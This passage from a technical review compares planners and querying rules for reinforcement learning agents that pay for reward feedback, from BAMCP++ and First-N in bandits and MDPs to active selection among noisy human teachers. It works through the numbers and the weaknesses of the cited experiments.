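    if no steps are left: return 0
    if N(h) < k:
        N(h) += 1
        return rollout(s, M, q)
    (i, a) = the action with the highest UCT score at h
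    draw s' and r from M
    if i = 1:
        train q on (s, a, r, s')
        R = r - c + simulate(s', h + (1, a, r, s'), M, q)
    else:
        R = r + simulate(s', h + (0, a, null, s'), M, q)
    N(h) += 1;  N(h, i, a) += 1
    Q(h, i, a) += (R - Q(h, i, a)) / N(h, i, a)
    return R

rollout(s, M, q):
    R = 0
    while steps are left:
        pick a at random, favoring high values in q
        draw s' and r from M
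        R += r;  s = s'
    return R
```

Setting k = 1 and never training q gives essentially the original BAMCP.

The rollout picks actions from a *Boltzmann distribution*, in which an action's probability is proportional to exp(value/temperature). At a low temperature it nearly always picks the highest-valued action, and as the temperature rises its choices become close to uniformly random.

Suppose both arms of the bandit start with a value of 0.5 in q, and training moves an arm's value halfway towards each observed reward. If a simulated query of the left arm returns a 1, that arm's value rises to 0.75, and at a temperature of 0.1 the rollout then pulls it about 92% of the time. If the query returns a 0, the left arm's value falls to 0.25, and the rollout pulls the right arm about 92% of the time. Over 14 pulls, using the answer adds about 1.5 to the average return, which is more than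 the query cost of 0.5. The search can therefore estimate that the query is worthwhile before building any of the tree beyond that query.

The copy must train only on queried rewards. The simulation generates a reward on every pull, and training on all of them would let the simulated agent learn about the arms without querying, so paying for a query would seem pointless. Rollouts never query, so in the published pseudocode the copy stops learning when the simulation leaves the tree.

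In an MDP, the copy also shares information across the episodes of a simulation. It has one value for each action in each state, so a reward queried in the first episode affects what the rollout does in that state in every later episode. The tree, by contrast, has to learn what to do after each history separately.

As Schulze and Evans point out, BAMCP++ keeps BAMCP's guarantee of convergence, because rollouts no longer matter once the tree covers every history.

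### What the changes cost

Each simulation takes longer in BAMCP++ than in BAMCP because it has to copy the Q-learner, update the copy after every simulated query, and compute the probability of each action at every step of the rollout. BAMCP++ still keeps the saving from root sampling, because it draws only one model per simulation.

Waiting before expanding a node also makes the tree smaller. With k = 10, 200,000 simulations create at most about 20,000 nodes, enough to cover every history of up to five pulls in a two-armed bandit but not every history of six. BAMCP++ therefore has a shallower tree but better estimates at its leaves, which is a worthwhile trade-off only if the rollout policy is reasonably good.

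Schulze and Evans compare this design with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, in which a fast learner also guides a slower search. AlphaZero's learner is a neural network trained to predict the results of earlier searches. The learner in BAMCP++ starts with almost no data and must learn within a single simulation.

Schulze and Evans gave both planners 200,000 simulations per decision. They mention that BAMCP++ has slower rollouts, so it had more computing time, but they give no running times, and we don't know how much BAMCP would have improved with the same time. They also tested the two changes only together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Neither search was necessary for the bandit itself, since planning 30 pulls exactly requires considering only 46,376 beliefs.

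### How BAMCP++ behaved

On the two-armed bandit, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible return minus the cost of three queries at most horizons above 15. This benchmark is demanding because it assumes the better arm is known from the start. But the arms' success probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, are easy to tell apart and suit a prior that favors extreme values, so the test doesn't show how BAMCP++ would do with arms that are closer together.

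With fewer pulls, BAMCP++ queried too little. It did poorly with a horizon of 12, where Schulze and Evans note that a Bayes-optimal agent would query. They explain that a query is optimal only if the agent plays flawlessly afterwards, so most simulations that begin with one turn out badly. In this bandit, the agent's play can be slightly less than flawless. Querying once beats never querying if the agent uses the answer on more than four of the 11 later pulls and picks at random on the rest. With 30 pulls, the threshold is the same, but the agent has 29 later pulls in which to reach it. This probably explains why rollouts that only partly exploit the answer are good enough at long horizons but not at short ones.

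Schulze and Evans tracked the estimated values of querying and not querying on the first pull as the number of simulations increased, using a horizon of 15. Querying is the better choice, but after 100,000 simulations the search still estimated a higher value for not querying. By the calculation above, querying once and then committing to an arm has an expected return of 8.75, compared with 7.5 for never querying. However, querying on the second pull instead has an expected return of 8.625, so the difference in value between querying and not querying on the first pull can be as small as 0.125.

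Noise alone probably didn't cause this error. Returns at this horizon have a standard deviation of roughly 5, so if each option had received half of the 100,000 simulations, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.03. UCT doesn't divide its simulations evenly, but the averages should still have been fairly precise. A more likely cause is bias, because the averages include returns from poor continuations. BAMCP++ improves the rollouts but still averages returns as BAMCP does.

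Schulze and Evans also tested BAMCP++ on Late Fork, with two unavoidable actions before the choice at the fork. The query cost was again 0.5, and the agent had Beta(0.5, 0.5) priors for the rewards. The agent knew where every action led in one condition and had to learn this in the other, starting from a prior that favored transitions leading mostly to one state.

Average returns over 50 runs were close to the maximum when the agent had more than 17 episodes. This is only slightly more than the 15 pulls it needed in the bandit, even though 17 episodes take 51 steps. The two problems have a similar number of useful choices because only the reward at the fork can affect what the agent does.

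With 20 episodes, BAMCP++ also queried where a Bayes-optimal agent would. Its probability of querying was zero at the unavoidable actions and above zero at the fork. When the transitions were unknown, the agent was still given the actions available in each state, so it could identify the first two actions as unavoidable.

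## Do the tree-search planners beat simple querying rules?

BAMCP++ runs 200,000 simulations before every decision. This computation is worthwhile only if BAMCP++ earns more than rules that need very little of it, such as querying every action twice and then stopping. Schulze and Evans compared BAMCP++ with two simple rules on problems larger than the bandit and the three-state Late Fork.

### Two simple rules

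Under the *First-N* rule, the agent queries an action's reward only the first N times it takes that action in a given state. With N = 2, a query cost of 0.5 and 15 state-action pairs, the agent spends at most 15 on queries. The rule doesn't depend on the answers or the number of steps left. The designer picks N from trial runs, or from knowledge of how noisy the rewards are.

A querying rule doesn't choose physical actions, so Schulze and Evans combined it with a Q-learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes explores at random. Under First-N, the learner never explores an action it has already queried N times, so it explores only actions it can still learn about.

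The *mind-changing cost heuristic* is a rule for when to stop querying. Krueger and colleagues designed it for bandits. It compares the cost of enough queries to change the agent's mind about the best arm with the reward the agent expects to lose by committing now. The agent queries if

c × m < α × L

Here L is the expected loss, over all the remaining pulls, from committing to the arm that currently looks best instead of the arm that really is best. The constant α is a setting to tune. The number m is a rough estimate of how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up:

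m = max(1, ⌈2 × minᵢ ((Tᵢ + 1) × Δᵢ)²⌉)

Tᵢ is the number of observations of arm i, Δᵢ is the gap between its estimated mean and the leader's, and the brackets round up. The minimum is over every arm except the leader. An arm with ten observations and an estimated mean 0.2 below the leader's gives m = 10. The square is probably there because successes and failures partly cancel, so a lead of k successes takes on the order of k² observations to disappear by chance.

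For two arms with flat priors and T pulls left, m is 1 and L is T/6. At c = 0.5 and α = 1/2, the agent makes its first query if T is above 6. Querying once and then committing breaks even at 7 pulls, so the heuristic is about right in this case. It also avoids the mistake of stopping queries just because one more answer couldn't change the agent's choice, since m can cover several queries.

Schulze and Evans adapted the heuristic to MDPs, where the agent queries if

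c × μ < E × (Qmax − V)

E is the number of episodes left and V is the value per episode of the best policy the agent knows. Qmax is an upper limit on what any policy could earn in an episode. The number of queries needed to change the agent's choice of policy, m, is hard to estimate in an MDP, so the paper replaces it with a constant μ and tunes it.

This condition doesn't depend on the agent's state, so the agent queries wherever it goes, including at unavoidable actions. The upper limit can also keep the agent querying long after it has found the best policy. For example, if an episode could conceivably earn 1 but the best policy earns 0.7, then with c = 0.5 and μ = 10 the agent keeps querying until only 16 episodes remain.

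### Rules that estimate the value of information

Krueger and colleagues also tested several querying rules for MDPs, using an agent that is given the transition dynamics. The agent picks its physical actions by Thompson sampling, which never produces a query on its own, so a separate rule determines when to query.

To choose N, their *Simulated Query Rollout* draws environments from the agent's belief, simulates the agent through all its episodes under each candidate N, and picks the N with the best average result. This takes so much computation that it can compare only a few candidates. A version that needs less computation assumes that the simulated agent learns queried rewards without having to travel to them. The agent can rerun this version before every episode to adjust N to the time left.

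Even a well-chosen N is the same for every action. Krueger and colleagues therefore also tried giving each action its own number of queries:

N(s, a) = k × E × VOI(s, a) / c

VOI(s, a) is the expected gain per episode from knowing the exact average reward of action a in state s, and k controls how readily the agent queries. For an unavoidable action with an independent reward, the VOI is zero, so the agent never queries it.

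They estimated the VOI in two ways. *Greedy VOI* is the gain from learning one reward, given what the agent knows now. *Omniscient VOI* is the gain from learning that reward if the agent already knows all the others. With two flat-prior arms, learning one arm's mean exactly raises the expected reward from 1/2 to 5/8 if the other arm is still uncertain, a gain of 1/8. If the agent already knows the other arm's mean, the expected reward rises from 5/8 to 2/3, a gain of 1/24. With 960 episodes left, c = 10 and k = 1, the greedy estimate gives 12 queries of the arm and the omniscient estimate gives 4.

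Both estimates assume perfect knowledge of a reward, although a query reveals only one noisy sample. They also omit the reward the agent gives up by travelling to a state to query there.

Krueger and colleagues ran these rules for 4,096 episodes at query costs of 1 and 10. In the "long-Y", an environment of length 10 where only the two final states are worth querying, the VOI rules did better because they skipped the unavoidable states. In a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end, the cheaper version of Simulated Query Rollout did better. The VOI rules earned more reward there, but their additional queries cost more than the extra reward they earned. Results in a 4×4 grid were similar to those in the chain.

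The VOI agents also queried relatively little in the early episodes, when an answer would be useful for longest. Krueger and colleagues used only one sampled environment for each estimate, and in many samples a given reward did not affect the best policy. More samples per estimate might fix this. Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when the query cost was high. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation.

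### BAMCP++ against First-N and the mind-changing heuristic

Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP++, First-N and the MDP form of the mind-changing heuristic on 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, for 100 steps each. They also used longer versions of Late Fork and Early Fork. The query cost was always 0.5. The table gives average returns with standard deviations in brackets, and the number after each fork's name sets its length.

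| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 (8.8) | 55.7 (16) | 48.5 (17) |
| Late Fork 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 (0.7) | 26.1 (2.9) | 25.1 (9.0) |
| Late Fork 5, 30 episodes | 27.4 (0.2) | 25.6 (2.5) | 25.7 (8.2) |
| Early Fork 4, 30 episodes | 25.9 (1.9) | 24.5 (2.5) | 22.8 (11) |
| Early Fork 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 (3.7) | 23.7 (2.5) | 22.8 (10) |
| Late Fork 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 (0.7) | 46.3 (7.6) | 41.7 (12) |
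| Late Fork 5, 50 episodes | 43.5 (1.0) | 45.2 (5.3) | 42.1 (13) |
| Early Fork 4, 50 episodes | 41.2 (3.2) | 43.2 (8.8) | 40.1 (17) |
| Early Fork 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 (6.9) | 42.9 (5.5) | 39.3 (16) |

On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned 8% more than First-N. Schulze and Evans also plotted return against the number of queries for many settings of each method. BAMCP++ earned more without querying more, so they suggest it made better choices about where to explore and what to query.

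The lead of 4.5 is less certain than it looks. If the standard deviations describe the spread across the 25 MDPs, its standard error is about 3.7. All three methods ran on the same MDPs, so comparing them MDP by MDP could give a much clearer result, but the paper doesn't report this.

Schulze and Evans tuned BAMCP++ and First-N by grid search on random MDPs drawn from the same distribution as the 25 test problems, then used the same settings on the forks. The mind-changing heuristic did so badly under this procedure that they tuned it separately for each row. It had queried far too much, as one would expect from a rule that compares the agent's policy with an upper limit that might be impossible for any policy to reach. Separate tuning gave the heuristic an advantage, but it still came last in seven of the nine rows.

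The test problems somewhat favored First-N. All rewards were 0 or 1, so their variance could never exceed 1/4, and the best actions were rarely almost tied. One value of N could therefore suit every action. Schulze and Evans point out that rewards could have a variance of 1 for one action and 1,000 for another. Estimating both averages equally precisely would take 1,000 times as many queries for the second action, so any single N would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

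Schulze and Evans also give no reference point for the scores on the random MDPs. They don't report the Bayes-optimal return, which nobody could compute exactly at that size, or the return of an agent that knows the true MDP, which is easy to compute. Without either, a score of 60.2 could be close to the best possible or far below it.

### Why the planner fell behind on longer problems

The forks do have a reference point, because the most an agent can earn is 1 per episode. Subtracting each score from that maximum gives the amount each method lost to queries and poor choices:

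| Problem | BAMCP++, 30 episodes | BAMCP++, 50 episodes | First-N, 30 episodes | First-N, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fork 4 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Late Fork 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Early Fork 4 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Early Fork 5 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

First-N loses almost the same amount over 50 episodes as over 30, while the loss for BAMCP++ more than doubles on every fork. First-N wastes queries on actions that don't matter, but it pays for them only once and afterwards mostly follows a good path.

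Schulze and Evans attribute the decline to the fixed number of simulations. Early Fork 5 with 50 episodes has ten states and 250 steps, so its search tree is far larger than those of the shorter problems, but BAMCP++ still had 200,000 simulations per decision. Even if the agent knew all the transitions, one five-step episode would have 2 × 3⁵ = 486 possible histories, since each step ends with a reward of 0, a reward of 1 or no query. Two episodes would have 236,196, which is already more than the number of simulations. For the other 48 episodes, the search depends almost entirely on its rollouts.

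The longer horizon seems to have made BAMCP++'s decisions worse. Over 30 episodes of Early Fork 5, it earned 0.79 per episode after subtracting query costs. An agent that then stopped querying and kept to its best path should earn at least that much in each later episode, for a total of about 39.7 after 50 episodes. BAMCP++ earned 32.9. The same calculation gives 47.0, 45.7 and 43.2 for the other three forks, all higher than BAMCP++'s scores and about equal to First-N's.

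A perfect planner couldn't lose reward in this way, because it could always choose the 30-episode plan and then repeat the best path. An approximate planner might therefore do better if it planned as though fewer episodes remained. Schulze and Evans didn't test this. It would not have been enough on Early Fork 5, where First-N earned 42.9.

### The bandit test again

Tucker and colleagues tested simple rules on the two-armed bandit that Schulze and Evans had used for BAMCP++, with the same query cost and horizons.

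The mind-changing heuristic, in its bandit form, did better than BAMCP++. Both came close to the three-query benchmark at longer horizons, but below about 15 pulls the heuristic was already querying usefully while BAMCP++ did no better than chance. With 12 pulls, for example, querying once and then committing to an arm earns about 7.5 on average in this bandit, clearly more than the 6 earned by pulling at random.

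Tucker and colleagues also tested rules based on confidence bounds, which are ranges that should contain each arm's true average with high probability. Their *Fixed-N* rule sets the total number of queries in advance, unlike First-N, which sets a number for each action:

n = (T × K / 2c)^(2/3), with K = 8√(k log(kT/δ))

Here k is the number of arms and δ is the allowed probability that the bounds fail. At the usual setting of δ = 0.5, these rules did worse than chance. Fixed-N did so because it queries too often. With two arms and 40 pulls, its formula gives about 100 queries, so the agent queries on every pull and spends 20. Even if it always pulled the better arm, it would finish with 12 after query costs, while random pulling earns 20.

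When Tucker and colleagues raised δ to 50 and then 250, Fixed-N and another confidence-bound rule matched or beat both BAMCP++ and the mind-changing heuristic. A probability can't exceed 1, so at these values δ is no longer a probability and only makes the agent stop sooner. They chose δ after seeing the results on one bandit, which shows that a good stopping point exists but is much weaker evidence than finding that point in advance.

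The published formulas don't fully explain these results. Tucker and colleagues report using α = 0.1 for the mind-changing heuristic. With flat priors, that value would rule out a first query unless more than 30 pulls remained, yet their agent queried at horizons below 15. At δ = 250 and 40 pulls, the logarithm in the formula for K is negative, so K is not a real number. Their programs presumably estimated some of these quantities differently.

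The heuristic's success also depends on the type of bandit. In larger tests with a query cost of 1 and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000 pulls, Tucker and colleagues found that the heuristic committed to an arm earlier than their confidence-bound rules and was much more likely to choose the wrong one. This does little harm if the arms are similar or the horizon is short. When the arms differed more clearly and the horizon was longer, the confidence-bound rules did better.

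### Where planning should help more

A defender of tree search can reply that bandits are a poor test of its advantages. A bandit agent can make all its queries first, so its main decision about querying is when to stop.

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide where to query and whether a state is worth travelling to. BAMCP++ can weigh all these decisions together, unlike First-N and the mind-changing heuristic. The results on the random MDPs fit this argument, as do BAMCP++'s small but consistent leads on the 30-episode forks.

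But an agent can adapt its queries to its situation without tree search. Tucker and colleagues did this with their *Delta Max Regret* rule, which queries if

c ≤ (T − t) × (Φ(now) − Φ(after the query))

where t is the current step and Φ is an upper bound on the reward the agent loses per step because of its uncertainty. They tested the rule in contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a description of its options before each choice. For the confidence bounds they used, the agent can calculate how much an answer would reduce Φ before paying for it.

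In one test on data from Yahoo's front page, the agent chose among 20 news articles for each visitor. Delta Max Regret earned as much per step as a model trained on all the data for free. Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more labels than it needed. Schur and colleagues found the same weakness on bandits with 50 related arms, where Fixed-N lost more than rules that adapted to the answers.

A contextual bandit is still easier than an MDP because the agent's action doesn't affect which context comes next. The closest equivalents for MDPs are the VOI rules from Krueger and colleagues, which give each action its own number of queries and skip the unavoidable ones. Schulze and Evans left these rules out of their comparison. They wanted to know how well model-free learners could do, so they compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learners that queried every state indiscriminately.

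BAMCP++ therefore had three advantages on the random MDPs: a model of the environment, an informative prior and a tree search. The experiment can't separate their effects. A useful control would be an agent with the same model and prior that uses Thompson sampling to act and a VOI rule to query. If it also scored about 60, the tree search would have contributed very little.

### How much the prior matters

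The prior may have contributed a lot to BAMCP++'s performance, because Schulze and Evans gave it the exact distribution from which they drew the random MDPs. That distribution favored actions that nearly always lead to the same one or two states, and rewards that are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, so BAMCP++ could draw strong and usually correct conclusions from a single observation. The Q-learners got the same information only indirectly, when their settings were tuned.

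In *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues call this kind of test optimistic because designers rarely know the true distribution of problems. They compared BAMCP and other methods on three families of random MDPs in which the agent knew the rewards but had to learn the transitions. They ran every test twice, once with the correct prior and once with a uniform one.

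BAMCP was a very good choice on two of the three families when it had the correct prior. With the uniform prior, and excluding a method that needs long computation in advance, only one simple method reached the top group on all three. It estimated the MDP from experience and usually took the action that looked best, but occasionally took a random one. BAMCP reached the top group at large computing budgets on only one family. So a simple method can outperform a Bayesian planner when the prior is wrong, though nobody has repeated this test with paid queries.

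Even a small error in the prior can reduce the reward a planner collects. In the infinite grid from Guez and colleagues, a cell's chance of holding a reward is the product of a column parameter, drawn from Beta(1, 2), and a row parameter, drawn from Beta(2, 1). Over the first 200 steps on 50 such grids, BAMCP collected clearly less reward when it planned with the two priors swapped.

Swapping the priors changes only what the agent infers from finding a reward. The average reward it expects from a new cell is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 either way. Under the correct prior, finding a reward raises the chance of a reward elsewhere in the same column to 1/3 and elsewhere in the same row to 1/4. The swapped prior reverses these numbers, so the agent tends to search along rows when it should search along columns.

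BAMCP saw every reward in the grid for free, so it could correct its beliefs as it acted. When queries are paid, an agent with a confident but wrong prior may never make the queries that would correct it. Suppose the agent's prior is Beta(8, 2) for the left arm and Beta(2, 8) for the right, so it expects 0.8 from the left and 0.2 from the right. Under this prior, perfect knowledge of both arms would add only about 0.00011 to the agent's expected reward per pull. At a query cost of 0.5, that knowledge would be worth the cost of a single query only if more than 4,500 pulls remained.

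Suppose the left arm actually succeeds 10% of the time and the right arm 80%. With 4,000 pulls, the Bayes-optimal agent never queries, always pulls the left arm and earns about 400 instead of the 3,200 it could earn from the right arm. If it saw its rewards without paying for queries, its estimate for the left arm would fall below 0.2 after about 60 pulls and it would switch. A better search would not help, because never querying is the optimal plan under this prior. First-N with N = 10 would spend 10 on queries and almost certainly find the better arm.

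## What changes when feedback comes from fallible teachers with different prices?

In active reinforcement learning, every query costs the same and reveals the true reward. With human judges, an expert usually charges more than a crowdworker, and both make mistakes. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that can choose between several judges, called teachers. The paper cites three well-known projects that trained language models on human comparisons. All three treated the feedback as if it came from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

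### The hidden utility bandit

A *hidden utility bandit* has arms, items and teachers. When the agent pulls an arm, it gets a random item, drawn with probabilities specific to that arm. The agent sees the item but not its utility, which is fixed and counts as reward. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can spend the step asking a teacher which of two items is better. It then pays that teacher's fee, f, and earns nothing on that step.

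In the main example, a system recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. Each day it either recommends a conference, and the student reads a paper from it, or asks a professor to compare two kinds of paper. The items are application, benchmark and theory papers, with relevance scores of 8, 5 and 1:

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 |
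| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 |

At first, the agent knows neither the scores nor the percentages. It learns the percentages by recommending conferences and seeing which papers appear, but it can learn about relevance only from the professors.

All teachers share one utility function U, and they make mistakes according to the Boltzmann model:

Pr(teacher prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(i) − U(j))))

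The number β is the teacher's *rationality*. A teacher with β = 0 guesses, and a teacher with a very large β almost always picks the better item. Teachers with β values in between make more mistakes when the two items are close in utility. The three professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the agent knows these values.

Freedman and colleagues turn this into a POMDP. The hidden state is fixed and consists of the utility function and the arms' percentages. The actions are the arms and the teachers. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the arm's average utility, and asking a teacher gives a reward of −f. After a pull, the agent observes an item. After a query, it observes a randomly chosen pair of items and the teacher's answer. In both cases, it then updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

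### What a query costs now

| | Active reinforcement learning | Hidden utility bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during a query | The agent acts and earns as usual | None |
| Price | c for every query | The teacher's fee, plus the lost pull |
| Answer | The true reward of the current action | Which of two items the teacher prefers |
| Mistakes | None | More likely with a low β or a small difference |
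| What the agent learns without a query | Nothing about rewards | Which item the arm produced |

Even a free query reduces the agent's reward if it delays the next pull by a step. Freedman and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step. If the best arm has an average utility of 5.6 under the agent's belief, pulling it forever is worth 560, but starting one step later is worth 554.4. To break even, a free query must raise the expected utility of the agent's later pulls by about 0.057 per step. With a fee of 3, the required increase is about 0.087.

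The lost pull also makes the zero point of the utility scale matter. In active reinforcement learning, adding 10 to every reward has no effect on whether the agent should query. In a hidden utility bandit, it means the agent gives up 10 more utility with each lost pull. The teachers' answers stay the same, because they depend only on differences in utility. The agent therefore can't learn from comparisons how much it gives up by asking, and has to get this from its prior.

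Making all the queries first may no longer be the best plan either, because each pull now shows what an arm produces. An agent may do better to pull for a while, learn which items distinguish the leading arms, and then ask about those items.

### Why a noisier teacher can be more informative

In the conference example, knowing the order of the three kinds of paper isn't enough to choose between ICLR and ICML. If an application paper is worth 8, ICLR is better, by 6.6 to 5.6, but if it is worth 6, ICML is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. Application papers are the most relevant in both cases, so a teacher who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both.

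A teacher who sometimes makes mistakes reveals the size of the difference through how often they happen. If the teacher prefers i to j with probability P, the difference in utility is ln(P / (1 − P)) / β. The next table shows how often teachers with different β values would prefer an application paper to a benchmark paper:

| β | If application papers are worth 8 | If they are worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
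| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.75% | 50.25% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| 50 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

In 20 comparisons, a teacher with β = 1 would choose the benchmark paper about once in the first case and about five times in the second, which is usually enough of a difference to tell the cases apart.

Freedman and colleagues say that asking the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than asking the one with β = 50. This is true in principle, because the accurate professor's answers give no information about which case is true. But the noisy professor's two percentages differ by only half a point, so separating them by two standard errors would take about 40,000 answers, and Freedman and colleagues' agents had only 1,000 steps.

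The most useful teacher is somewhere in between. Once the agent has a rough idea of the difference, the information in each answer is proportional to β² × P × (1 − P). This is largest when β times the difference is about 2.4, so the best teacher for measuring a difference is right about 92% of the time.

### Choosing a teacher one step ahead

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, studied only the choice of teacher. Their agent receives a random pair of items at each step. For each teacher, it calculates how far its belief would be from the truth, on average, after one answer from that teacher. It then asks the teacher whose answer would leave the smallest average error.

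They tested the method on restaurant recommendations. A restaurant's reward was a weighted sum of its cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly, and the agent had to learn the three weights. It could choose from 21 teachers with β values from 0 to 4. In 100 runs of 100 queries, each run with a different set of weights, the method learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher, choosing teachers at random or always using β = 1. The most informative β fell over time. Highly rational teachers were best at first, when the agent was still finding out which restaurants were better, and less rational ones were best later, when it was estimating how much better they were.

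This agent never has to decide whether to ask, because it has no arms to pull and pays no fees. It also aims for accurate weights, not good recommendations. Doubling all three weights doesn't change which restaurant is best, so an answer can make the agent's belief more accurate without improving any recommendation.

### Searching with POMCPOW

Freedman and colleagues call their own method *Active Teacher Selection* (ATS). It plans several steps ahead with a tree search called POMCPOW. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) developed POMCPOW for observations such as distance readings in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. Like BAMCP, it uses root sampling and UCT.

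When readings are continuous, no two simulations produce exactly the same number, so every simulation starts a new branch and the search tree never gets past the first step. Limiting the number of branches makes the tree deeper, but each node then contains only one possible hidden state. The search plans as if one action would remove all uncertainty, so it never pays for information.

POMCPOW instead keeps a list of possible states at each node, weights each state by how likely the node's observation is in that state, and continues the simulation from a state drawn according to these weights. Suppose a node represents a teacher with β = 1 preferring a benchmark paper to an application paper. A state in which application papers are worth 8 has a weight of 0.047, and one in which they are worth 6 has a weight of 0.269, so the search continues from the second almost six times as often. Sunberg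 and Kochenderfer tested POMCPOW on a pursuit task in which an accurate reading of the target's position subtracted 5 from the reward and catching the target added 100. It averaged 29.3, compared with 16.4 for a similar search without the weights.

Freedman and colleagues chose POMCPOW because it can handle many possible hidden states, but they didn't compare it with other planners. The conference problem has only three items, so simulations often repeat the same observations, and a simpler search might have worked too.

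The paper compares three rollout policies. One chose randomly among arms and teachers, one chose randomly among arms only, and one always pulled the arm with the highest expected utility under the current belief. The best-arm policy earned the most, which fits the earlier finding that a search undervalues queries unless its rollouts use the answers. But the paper doesn't specify whether "current belief" includes answers from the simulation itself. If it doesn't, a simulated answer can't change which arm the rollout pulls.

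### The conference test

Freedman and colleagues created 20 conference problems with different relevance scores and percentages, and ran each method 25 times on each problem, for 1,000 steps each time. The professors charged no fees, so the only downside of a query was giving up a recommendation.

Freedman and colleagues compared ATS with two random agents, one choosing among all the actions and the other only among the arms, and three "naive" agents. The naive agents acted randomly for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, split about evenly between recommendations and queries. They then estimated the scores and percentages and recommended the conference that looked best for the rest of the run. The researchers modeled the naive agents on the usual practice of collecting a batch of human feedback, fitting a reward model and then training on it.

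ATS earned the most discounted reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. It recommended the best conference about as often as the naive agents that explored for 100 or 200 steps. It made fewer queries at the start and kept querying occasionally throughout the run.

The naive agents were weak baselines, though. With a discount of 1% per step, the first 50 steps carry about 40% of the total weight and the first 200 carry 87%. The agent that explored for 200 steps earned nothing on about half of them.

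The naive agents also had to learn from the professor with β = 0.01. If all of the roughly 100 queries in the longest exploration phase went to this professor, each pair of items would get about 33 answers. The estimated difference in relevance would then have a standard error of about 35 points, while the true scores in the example differ by at most 7. It's hard to see how the naive agents found the best conference so often from such poor estimates, so their programs may have used the answers differently from the published formula. A fairer baseline would ask the most accurate professor a few questions and then commit to a conference.

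In a second comparison, ATS could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. It earned less and recommended all three conferences about equally often. This result is surprisingly poor, because a random professor is still right about two thirds of the time when the papers clearly differ, and a few dozen answers should reveal the order.

One possible explanation is that the agent treated the random professor as a single teacher with one β. A professor who is right 67% of the time would need a β of about 0.7 for a difference of 1 and about 0.1 for a difference of 7, so no single value fits both. If the assumed β was too high, the agent would have taken each wrong answer as strong evidence that the two papers were almost equally relevant. In that case, part of the advantage of choosing a teacher came from knowing who had answered.

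In an appendix, Freedman and colleagues set the professors' fees in the ratio 1:2:3, then raised them proportionally. As the fees rose, ATS queried the professors less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

### The vaccine trial

Freedman and colleagues also applied ATS to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial. The arms are Vaccine A, Vaccine B and no vaccine, and the items are a patient's symptoms: none, a cough or a fever, with utilities of 8, 3 and 0.5. The "teachers" are medical tests, which compare two kinds of symptoms:

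| Test | β | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | 0.31 |

On average, Vaccine A earns 7.5 per patient, Vaccine B earns 5.75 and no vaccine earns 5.0.

An agent that chose among the three arms at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more discounted reward than ATS, but it never learned which vaccine was best. ATS and the naive agents all identified Vaccine A as the best, but the naive agents spent far more on testing.

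Freedman and colleagues say that the random agent probably earned more because it avoided the large loss of reward from testing. Most of that loss comes from giving up a step, since a random arm earns about 6.08 on average and even the most expensive test has a fee of only 0.31. A real trial could vaccinate one patient and test another on the same day, so the simulation probably overstates this loss.

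The result also depends on the discount. Always giving Vaccine A earns 750 in discounted reward and choosing at random earns about 608, so an agent could spend roughly its first 20 steps only on tests and still match random choice if it then always gave Vaccine A. Without discounting, 1,000 steps of Vaccine A earn about 1,400 more than random choices, enough to offset about 180 RT-PCR tests, including the steps lost to testing. Freedman and colleagues assume that the trial has two goals, finding the best vaccine and reducing infections during the trial. But the agent maximizes only discounted utility, so knowing the best vaccine matters only for the rewards it brings within the simulation.

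A perfect planner would earn at least as much as the random agent on average over its prior, since it could also choose at random. This was a single problem, so we can't tell whether ATS searched poorly or the problem was unfavorable for its prior.

The β values may also make the tests too accurate. Freedman and colleagues derived them from published figures for how often each test detects an infection. For two items that differ in utility by 1, the values in the table give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, which would be plausible for real tests. But in the simulation, having no symptoms and having a fever differ in utility by 7.5, so the survey is right 94% of the time and the other two tests are almost never wrong.

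### Unknown and changing reliability

ATS requires a value of β for each teacher. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from how often a teacher picks the worse of two items, provided it is already known which item is worse. If the size of the difference is unknown, the agent can still compare teachers by using the same pair for all of them. In a simulation with true β values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues call accurate. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is small enough to show which teacher is better but much too large to measure a β of 0.01.

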